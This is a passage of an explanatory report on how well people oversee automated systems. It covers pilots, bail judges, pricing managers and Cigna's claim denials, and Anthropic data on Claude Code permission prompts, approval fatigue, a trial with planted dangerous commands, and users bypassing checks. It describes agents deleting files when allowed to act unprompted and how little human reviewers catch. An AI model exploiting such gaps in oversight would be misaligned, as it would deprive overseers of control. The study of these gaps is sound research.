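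The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson gives an example of automation doing more than the user asked. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions already programmed for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which requires a new descent. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the old restrictions still apply, and the aircraft may break one. Pilots often miss the deletion because they check the things they expect to change. The new runway appears as requested, so they have no particular reason to look at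 the altitudes. Similarly, a clerk who approves a change to a supplier's address would probably check the address, and might not notice that the software had also reset the payment terms.

Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to detect one error still missed it. Olson blames the layout, which was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The 1999 paper describes comparing graphic and text displays, and Olson argues elsewhere that pilots can often judge a descent path more easily from a picture than from figures. An employer could apply this to invoices by showing the clerk a payment beside the supplier's last three, with any difference highlighted.

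Pilots whose system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically had less work, but they were also less aware of their current altitude and less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some were slow to intervene or tried to troubleshoot an autopilot that was working normally. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automated system. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet gained enough experience to replace it.

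Olson (1999) reports in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, and so did pilots with low trust in the automation. The second result is surprising because pilots who distrust a system might be expected to watch it closely. Together with the students who underrated their aid but relied on it anyway, it suggests that telling reviewers to be suspicious of software will not necessarily help them find its errors.

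This is strong evidence against assuming that a right of consent protects people from mistakes. The pilots were trained professionals with the authority to refuse. They also met a conflict in every descent, far more often than they would on real flights, so the experiment may understate the problem. They did better at goal conflicts, where the proposal itself was wrong, than at implementation conflicts. A reviewer who sees only what an automated system has been asked to do, not how it will do it, may also miss implementation conflicts.

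### When reviewers know no more than the software

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how well American high school students had done in a maths test. Dietvorst and colleagues had used the same task to study small adjustments. Participants could get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit each recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

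Being able to adjust the model's recommendations made people more willing to use it. They chose it about 73% of the time, compared with 66% when they could not make changes. But their changes made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants who could adjust the recommendations were also more confident in the predictions they submitted.

Participants in Sele and Chugunova's study changed 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't simply approving whatever they saw. But they were slightly less likely to change recommendations with large errors, defined as those at least 26 percentiles from the student's true result. They adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the more accurate ones, and made smaller adjustments when they did change them. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

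That conclusion about quality control is fair, but the participants had little chance of doing better. They saw the same facts about each student as the model did. If those facts suggested an average result and the student did very badly, nothing on the screen would have shown it. They also received no feedback, so they could not learn which of their changes helped. The experiment is therefore better evidence that review adds little when reviewers have no information the model lacks than that people are careless. A clerk who sees only the invoice the software has already read would have the same difficulty.

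### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which errors were rare and, in principle, recognisable. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a programming study with Claude Code, which asked them for permission before it acted. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but approving it would not run anything dangerous. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the test was about.

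Only 143 testers blocked the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that reviews an agent's actions and blocks those it considers risky. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It alone stopped 800, and the testers alone stopped six. These figures give the rest of the table:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
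|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the software and the tester would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the software blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed (six of 116). If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Perhaps the commands that the software missed also looked harmless to people.

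The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, although longer sessions may also have differed in other ways, such as the work the testers were doing. Turan's simulation also appears to have overestimated how often human reviewers catch wrong actions, since these testers were below its 20% minimum from the start.

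At a 13.6% catch rate, the clerk's review would cost about $1.40 per payment and prevent an average loss of about $0.68. The review would cost less if the clerk clicked through each prompt in a few seconds instead of spending ninety, so it might still break even, but it would offer little protection.

There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human oversight. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the trial to explain why it was making automated approval the default. Anthropic reported how many dangerous commands each side caught but not how many safe ones each side blocked, and a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones.

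The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Some may have recognised the command as dangerous but approved it anyway because any damage would be confined to a test environment. The trial counted approvals, which don't show whether a tester noticed the danger. Developers working on their own code would have more reason to refuse. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so it is hard to say how much the figure would change in ordinary use.

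People in another simulation did much better, so the artificial setting probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people with no software background supervise an imaginary assistant for a day and approve or deny each of its 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

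Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions they saw were unwanted, so they had a reason to keep looking. Each request described in plain language what the assistant would do, including any recipient or amount, and there were only 18 requests. Some of their misses may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from the rarity of errors.

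### Call workers and a faulty score

The best evidence that people can notice wrong outputs at work comes from a software fault. Since August 2016, workers on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the inputs to the score, partly because it recorded zeros in place of people's histories. As a result, some families' scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers saw and the decisions they made.

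The workers paid attention to the tool but did not follow it blindly. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have put in its highest risk category. Afterwards they investigated 71%. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a case that appeared in that category. They investigated 66% of all the cases that appeared there, but only 57% of those that the fault had put there.

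They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. The recalculated score is only a better prediction and could itself be wrong, but the results of the visits also suggest that the decisions to investigate were often right.

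This success had limits. Workers still investigated most of the cases that the fault had wrongly put in the highest category, and outside that category they were not clearly less likely to investigate when a score was too high. Most of the displayed scores were close to the correct ones. Because the researchers studied past decisions, they could not vary the workers' circumstances to find out what had helped.

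De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to other information was a key factor. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, where the history that the software had miscounted was still correct. A worker could therefore form her own view of the family's situation and give the score less weight when it didn't fit, even if she didn't realise the score was faulty. The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had no other source of information, and a tester looking at a one-line command may not have had much either.

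The call workers also knew how to use the records because they had done the job before there was a score. The testers were professionals too, so expertise alone can't explain the difference, but they were working in an unfamiliar environment. The call workers also had more at stake, because a mistake could leave a child in danger or send an investigator to a family that didn't need one, while a tester lost nothing by approving the dangerous command.

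The call workers also had a real decision to make each time. They investigated about 45% of the reports they had discretion over, so neither answer could become automatic. Someone who approves almost every request has much more opportunity to form a habit. If this difference matters as much as the extra information, giving the invoice clerk purchase orders and delivery records will help, but perhaps less than it would if she also had to work out what the company owed before seeing the proposed payment.

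The tool gave workers a score without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the underlying facts might have helped workers spot the zeros and report the fault. They also suggest that workers might instead have trusted the summary and stopped looking at the original records, and so missed more of the children whose risk the software had underestimated.

They also ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well. These workers would have the same calls and records, but would never have had to interpret them without a score. If Bainbridge is right, the county may need to have new staff practise deciding without the score.

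## How batches and standing permissions change what people accept

The call workers in Allegheny County decided about one family at a time, but many operators accept a whole group of actions with a single decision. In general, the earlier they agree, the less information they have to go on. They approve a batch after the system has worked out the actions. They approve a plan earlier, when the system has described only the steps it will take. They can grant a standing permission months before there is anything to approve.

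When an invoice clerk approves 1,000 payments together, the supplier, amount and bank account for each one are already in the system, and she can check any of them. But she usually sees a summary, such as the number of payments and their total. Unless she opens the individual payments, she will miss any error that barely changes the summary.

A plan lets the clerk judge the purpose and order of the steps, which she couldn't do from a queue of separate payments. Suppose the company has bought a smaller firm, and the system proposes to copy that firm's 300 suppliers into its own records, merge the duplicates and pay whatever is overdue. She might object that somebody should check the overdue invoices first. But she can't see which suppliers the system will treat as duplicates, because it hasn't reached that step. In Olson and Sarter's terms, a plan should help her notice goal conflicts more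 than implementation conflicts.

With a standing permission, she can judge only from the description of a class and what she remembers of similar cases. Her rule for invoices under $200 from known suppliers may still be sensible. If a wrong payment of this size costs $100 on average, checking each payment prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.7 × 100 = $0.70 and costs about $1.40, so the company saves about 70 cents on each payment she doesn't check. Checking becomes worthwhile if the error rate for small invoices rises above about 2%, but she won't see the rise because she no longer looks at them. The rule may also lead to more wrong payments, because a dishonest supplier who learns of the limit can split a $900 invoice into five invoices for $180.

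### What a total can show

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes batch approval at the online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm chooses a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each specialise in one kind of clothing, can propose a deeper discount. Pricing managers then approve or reject these proposals in groups that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall discount level fits the country's commercial limits, without considering individual prices.

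Zalando's batches contain people's overrides of the algorithm rather than the algorithm's own prices, but the pricing managers are in much the same position as the clerk. Suppose a category manager proposes 20% off all 2,000 dresses in a group. Keeping half the dresses at full price and taking 40% off the other half would give the same average discount. A pricing manager who looks only at the average can't tell these proposals apart, although one may earn far more than the other. During the period studied, human overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

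Totals and averages are better at exposing some errors than others. Let n be the number of payments in the clerk's batch and σ the standard deviation of a single payment. If the payments vary independently, the standard deviation of their total is σ√n. Adding an error of δ to every payment moves the total by nδ, while an error of e in one payment moves it by e. In standard deviations of the total, the shifts are

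the same error in every payment: √n·δ/σ

an error in one payment: e/(σ√n)

In a batch of 1,000 payments, where single payments have a standard deviation of $1,000, overpaying every supplier by $100 raises the total by about 3.2 of the total's standard deviations. The clerk would probably notice that if she knew what a normal total was. A single $50,000 duplicate raises the total by about 1.6 standard deviations, and a $500 duplicate by less than 0.02. A larger batch therefore makes a widespread error easier to see in the total and an isolated error harder to see.

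Zalando's check suits the pricing managers' job, which is to keep a country's discounts at the right overall level. They cannot use it to judge individual discounts, and in field experiments at the company, some of the overrides raised profits while others lowered them. But the category managers at least think about individual products when they pick out the ones they want to change.

### Cigna's batch denials

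The American health insurer Cigna faces lawsuits alleging that no doctor properly considered the individual cases in its review process, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"). PxDx compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis does not meet the criteria in Cigna's coverage policy for that procedure, PxDx marks the service as medically unnecessary and sends the claim to a company doctor, who can sign the denial.

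*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for ProPublica, reported that doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Company documents indicated that doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 7,500 hours at the invoice clerk's ninety seconds per case.

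The time spent on each claim may have varied widely around the 1.2-second average. A doctor who read one claim in every 75 for 90 seconds and signed the other 74 without reading them would have the same average.

Cigna disputes this account and calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The company says it designed PxDx to speed up approvals of covered services, and that its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. Patients receive a letter that gives the reason and explains how to appeal. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

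Much of the dispute is about what the doctor is supposed to decide. Software can check whether a diagnosis code appears on the list for a procedure, and a doctor who reads the file adds little to that check. But deciding whether a particular patient needed a test requires knowing something about the patient. The plaintiffs argue that Cigna's plans and California law require a doctor to make that individual judgment. Cigna replies that its doctors can work quickly by relying on its coverage policies, which already define when each service is medically necessary.

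On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd granted part of Cigna's request to dismiss the case (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits because, as Courthouse News explains, the plaintiffs had not identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to those benefits. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs. The other three could still claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty to act in its members' interests, and two of them also kept a claim under California's unfair competition law.

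The judge wrote that letting an algorithm decide as long as "a medical director pushes the button" would conflict with the plain language of the plan and be an abuse of discretion. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he decided only that the alleged conduct could be unlawful. He did not decide whether Cigna's doctors actually worked this way.

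By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to apply to represent other patients as a class, and to allow written arguments until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Lawyers in a similar Connecticut case are sharing the questioning of Cigna's witnesses.

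### When more decisions lead to more overrides

A heavy workload did not make all managers at the Spanish fashion chain Zara accept whatever a pricing system proposed, contrary to the common expectation, which the Cigna allegations fit. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied how the managers set prices during clearance sales. Every week, the system recommended a price for each category, a set of similar products sold at the same price. One manager in each country had hundreds of prices to set each week, and could accept each recommendation or choose another price. In the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted 61.0% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% in countries where a franchise did.

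In countries with company-owned stores, each extra category in a product group was associated with a 2.64 percentage point rise in the probability that the manager would depart from a recommendation, a relative increase of 6.8% on a base of 39.0%. The departures were also about 23% larger. Franchise managers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to depart for each extra category, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

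Under Zara's pricing rules, more work could lead to more overrides. Once two categories reached the same price, they had to share a price for the rest of the sale. A manager could therefore override a recommendation in order to merge two categories, leaving one fewer price to set each week. With eight weeks left, merging two of six categories reduces the remaining decisions from 48 to 40. Managers had used this shortcut before the system arrived, and some in effect overrode the system to create their own batches. When managers departed from its recommendations, they typically ended up with one category fewer than it had proposed.

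Franchise managers may have saved effort by leaving the harder decisions to the system. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite research by Snyder and colleagues in which workers relied more on an algorithm's recommendations when they were busier. They also suggest that social pressure could explain the difference between franchise managers and managers of company-owned stores. The managers of company-owned stores all set prices at Zara's headquarters, where they may have felt they had to prove themselves to colleagues, while franchise managers worked separately. Or franchise managers may have thought the system was meant for complicated cases. The study used past records and could not vary anyone's workload, so it can't show which explanation is right.

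If both groups were trying to save effort, a heavy workload pushes people toward whichever answer takes less work. Which answer that is depends on how the employer designed the task. At an approval prompt, the quickest answer is usually yes. If the clerk has to type a reason for every rejection, a long queue will probably make her accept more. If she can pass a doubtful invoice to a colleague with one click, the same queue might make her accept fewer. Neither change would mean she had become better or worse at recognising errors.

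Zara also tried to raise acceptance by changing what managers saw. The system aimed to maximise revenue, but the managers' screens emphasised stock and speed of sales. In summer 2011 Zara added a score showing how much revenue each product group had earned relative to the original value of its stock. This had no significant effect on acceptance. In summer 2012 it added the manager's own score for the same group and week a year earlier, and acceptance among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 percentage points from the 46.4% base. The score probably meant little to managers until they had an earlier one to compare it with.

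Zara made each change everywhere at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to compare franchise managers with managers of company-owned stores. The company-store managers had helped design the changes and may have responded to them too. The effect also varied among franchise managers, with acceptance rising by 15.3 points in the quarter who had accepted least and falling by 4.7 points in the quarter who had accepted most. Part of this could be regression to the mean, since people with an unusually low or high rate in one season tend to be closer to average in the next.

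### Plans and single prompts

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The company suggests that people examine plans more closely and approve many single-action requests by reflex. That may well be true, but the rejection rates are weak evidence for it.

For one thing, a plan covers many actions. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one action, and her objections are independent, the chance that she objects to at least one of n actions is

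1 − 0.97ⁿ

For ten actions this is 26%, and for 16 it is 39%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise (2026)* finds that a user's instruction leads to about ten actions on average, and to about 16 when Claude makes most of the planning decisions. Many of those actions would not need permission, and a plan may take several instructions to complete, so the close match at 16 is a coincidence. But people could reject far more plans than prompts without paying closer attention to each action.

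People may also reject a plan out of preference rather than concern about safety. In the same research, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. A user with firm ideas about what she is building will reject a safe plan if she wants a different design, but she is less likely to care which command the agent uses to search a folder. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not yet carried it out.

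Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 500,000 occasions when people interrupted it. The most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

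The 3% figure is ambiguous too, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all the commands if nearly all were safe. The trial in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw is much better evidence of poor scrutiny. A fair comparison would need a similar trial for plans, in which researchers planted dangerous steps and counted how many people noticed them.

### Standing permissions that cover almost everything

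Many users eventually choose to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking. (A shell is a program that carries out typed commands.) Anthropic says this share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Few of these users had kept to narrow rules. About 5% of all active command-line users allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that runs a program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers this essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can, including deleting files. Together, these two groups account for 48 of the 49.5 percentage points.

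Some of the people who wrote broad rules probably did not mean to allow so much. A programmer who has approved the same Python test twenty times may write a rule that allows any Python code when she only wants to stop being asked about the test. This is like a clerk who wants to approve the monthly rent in advance but writes a rule that allows any bank transfer.

Other users avoid the prompts more directly. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. A standing permission that allows every command has nearly the same effect as a bypass.

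Broad exemptions are popular partly because they are easy to set up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safer alternative, a sandbox, which isolates the agent to limit the damage it can do. But users have to configure the sandbox for each new thing they want the agent to do, while a single setting turns off every prompt. Anthropic says permission fatigue was pushing engineers at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, toward bypassing the checks entirely. Prompts that each seem cautious can therefore leave an organisation with less protection than a few well-chosen permissions would. People who let agents act without asking have lost files as a result.

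An organisation could refuse rules that are too broad. Claude Code's auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, but still applies narrower ones. The broad rules take effect again if the user switches to another mode. An employer could also make each permission expire after a month, so that somebody has to look at recent cases before renewing it.

### Experienced users

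More experienced Claude Code users are more likely to let it act without approving each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of their sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between one stop and the next.

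Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, people tend to start with management by consent and move toward management by exception.

The change may have other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that some of the change may come from people gradually adjusting their settings, since Claude Code required approval by default when the company collected the data.

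The switch to automatic approval probably doesn't account for all the extra interruptions. Suppose experience changed only how often people used automatic approval, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as the share of automatic sessions rose from 20% to 40%, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and just 1% in the others. A difference that large is possible, but it seems more likely that experienced users also recognise sooner when the agent is on the wrong track.

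Users can interrupt more often and still supervise too little. The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and few people will watch a screen attentively for that long.

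An interruption also comes after the agent has started work, so it is of little use against an irreversible action. Anthropic had Claude assess nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through its API. Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared to make up only 0.8% of them. If the same rate applied to a turn of ten actions, about one turn in 13 would contain at least one irreversible action.

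In that sample, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. Complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous, but this pattern should worry advocates of selective review, who want people to concentrate on the actions where they can make the most difference.

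### When people accept in bulk

These studies did not vary the circumstances one at a time, so any explanation of why people accept in bulk is partly inference. Routine content is probably a large part of the reason. People write standing permissions for actions they have seen many times and found harmless. This is sensible when the rule covers only those actions, but risky when it also covers others that merely look similar, as the Python rules do.

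Past reliability is a good reason to accept decisions in bulk if an error would cost little. After carefully checking 300 payments and finding no errors, the clerk can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such payments are wrong. If an error costs $100, leaving the next payment unchecked risks an average loss of at most about $1, roughly the cost of checking it. For $50,000 payments, the same record is consistent with an average loss of up to $500 each.

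The ability to reverse a decision helps only if someone uses it in time. Zalando usually revises its discounts every week, so a poor one need not last long. Cigna says its doctors will overturn a denial if an appeal shows that the service was medically necessary, but the denial stands if the patient doesn't appeal.

Incentives matter because whoever accepts a batch may not pay for its errors. A company that pays a duplicate invoice loses its own money, but a patient may end up paying for an insurer's wrongful denial. The insurer therefore has less reason to pay for careful review, whether or not Cigna's doctors behaved as the plaintiffs allege. Tying people's pay to a system's goal does not always make them accept its recommendations. Zara tied managers' pay to the revenue they generated, which its system was designed to maximise, but the managers still rejected many of its recommendations.

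When there are too many cases to check individually, oversight depends largely on whether people can judge the summary. Zara's revenue score affected acceptance only once managers saw last year's figure beside it. The clerk's employer could likewise show her each supplier's total beside its total for the same week last year. If the 1,000 payments are spread evenly over 100 suppliers and vary as much as before, a $50,000 duplicate moves one supplier's total by nearly 16 standard deviations and the batch total by 1.6. A $500 duplicate moves the supplier's total by only about 0.16 standard deviations, so she would still need another way to find it.

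## Whether overrides improve decisions

It is hard to tell whether Zara's managers were right to reject so many of their system's prices. When a manager sells a coat for €60 instead of the recommended €80, the shop learns how many people buy it at €60 but not how many would have bought it at €80. The invoice clerk's overrides are easier to judge, because an invoice is right or wrong whatever she does with it, and someone can later check the ones she rejects.

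Comparing overridden coats with the rest doesn't solve the problem, because managers choose which coats to override. Suppose they mostly mark down styles that are selling badly. The styles they override bring in €400 a week each, and the others bring in €600. If the overridden styles would have brought in only €350 at the system's price, each override added €50 a week, although the comparison makes it look like a loss of €200. In general,

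observed difference = effect of the overrides + difference that would have existed anyway

which in this case is −200 = 50 + (350 − 600).

A company can measure the effect of its managers' overrides by blocking a random half of those they propose. The blocked and allowed cases then differ, on average, only in whether the override took effect. Courts are unlikely to allow this, but researchers can sometimes use chance events that happen anyway, such as which judge is on duty. If chance determines whether staff see the software's advice, the experiment measures the effect of the advice, which may be quite different from the effect of overriding it.

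### Overrides in retail

Zalando's category managers override its algorithm to deepen the discounts it sets, and the company has run two experiments in which it randomly blocked these overrides. It did not want to start by blocking overrides that might be good, so it needed to predict which were likely to be bad.

Every week, a program forecasts how much of each product the company will sell in each country at 15 levels of discount. According to Huelden and colleagues, the company used these existing forecasts to predict the profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference. It had not previously used this measure to judge people's pricing decisions.

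The first experiment covered only the lower-ranked half of overrides, on about 32,000 products in 12 countries. The researchers sorted similar products into groups and blocked every override in randomly chosen groups for 15 days. Grouping made it less likely that shoppers who found one pair of boots too expensive would distort the result by buying a similar pair from the comparison group. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they had no reason to change what they proposed.

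The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked overrides whatever their predicted quality.

| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all, measured over every product | −4% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: all, measured over products with overrides | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
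| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | −51% | −32% |

Blocking every override had little effect across the whole range because managers had overridden the algorithm for only about 7% of the product and country combinations. For the overridden products, revenue fell sharply, but the change in profit could have been due to chance. These averages combine overrides of very different quality. Blocking the higher-ranked overrides cut profit by 32%, so those overrides had been raising it by about 47%.

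The 237% gain in the first experiment overstates the effect because the baseline profit was small. Without the block, half of these products would have made money and the other half would have lost it. The lower-ranked overrides were also milder in the second experiment, where blocking overrides raised prices by about 14%, compared with about 30% in the first. Huelden and colleagues think the second experiment had too little data on the lower-ranked half to detect a gain. Even so, the evidence that bad overrides lose money comes mainly from the first experiment, and only the second provides evidence that good ones make money.

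Surprisingly, the company's own forecasts could identify the good overrides. If a manager knows about a trend that is missing from the forecasts, the forecasts should undervalue her discount. Huelden and colleagues suggest an explanation, which the experiments did not test. The company limits how deep the algorithm's discounts can be and how far it can move a price in a week, because forecasts are less reliable after a drastic change. Managers can exceed those limits, so some of the good overrides may be discounts that looked good in the forecasts but that the algorithm was not allowed to make. If so, managers improved decisions partly by taking risks that the company did not allow the algorithm to take.

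The evidence is better on why some overrides fail. Zalando's category managers always propose the same discount in every country, even though demand differs. When Zalando blocked their overrides, prices varied more between countries, which is consistent with the algorithm adapting to local demand. But the experiments do not show how much of the lost profit came from this uniformity rather than from other mistakes, such as overconfidence.

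Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. In the first experiment, blocking overrides cut sales by 65%, so Zalando had more stock left. If it later had to clear that stock at very low prices, the managers' discounts were worth more than the experiment suggests.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report that merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool at a retailer of replacement car parts reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining ones.

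A likely reason is that the tool has little sales history to learn from when a part is new, while a merchant may know that more cars will soon need it. When a part has sold steadily for ten years, the merchant has less to add to its sales history. This explanation is an inference from the pattern, but a retailer could act on the pattern without knowing the reason, by letting merchants override the tool on growing products and asking for evidence on the others. That rule is cruder than Zalando's ranking, but it doesn't require forecasting how each override will turn out.

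### Judges and bail

In bail decisions, researchers can observe the outcome of only one kind of override. The judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, given the risk that he will miss court or be arrested again. If she releases someone the software would have detained, researchers can see whether he does either. If she detains someone the software would have released, he has no chance to do either, so nobody finds out whether her override was right.

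Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. Software scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest and recommended detaining the riskiest, about 16% of defendants. The judges overrode 18% of all its recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

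A judge who releases more people will usually release some riskier ones, so a simple count of misconduct would penalise leniency. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the software at her own release rate:

effect of her discretion = M(judge) − M(software at the same release rate)

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 17% of those she releases miss court or are arrested again. If she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores, the rate would have been 14%, so her discretion raised it by three percentage points.

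Nobody can observe the 14% directly, because the judge detained some of the people the software would have released. The researchers estimated figures like this in three steps.

1. They took all the defendants at or below a particular risk score. Judges worked in rotating shifts, so which judge heard a case at a given time was close to random, and the judges faced similar defendants.
2. For each judge, they compared the share of this group she released with the rate of misconduct among those she released. Some judges released nearly everyone, so their rates were close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers fitted a line through all the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%.
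3. They repeated this for other risk scores until they had covered the range of the judges' release rates.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the software, and the rest did better. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although that estimate is less precise.

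The judges often seem to have detained the wrong people. Of those they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, and the researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that only about 9% of those they detained would have missed court or been arrested again. The 9% is very uncertain, because a small error in the estimate for all defendants would change it a lot.

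The software beat them without being especially accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial risk tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy. The area under the curve is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so a coin toss would score 0.5.

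The judges may have had goals other than minimising misconduct. The law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may still care more about violence than about a missed hearing. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the software. The method also depends on extending the line correctly. A more cautious version extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that. Under that version, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the software.

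The 90% figure may not apply to other kinds of operator. These judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The report contained some facts that the software did not use, but judges who spend longer with a defendant would have more chance to learn something useful.

### What the better judges did differently

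The better judges overrode the software about as often as the others, at similar levels of risk and for defendants with similar records. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in experience, political affiliation or legal training, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

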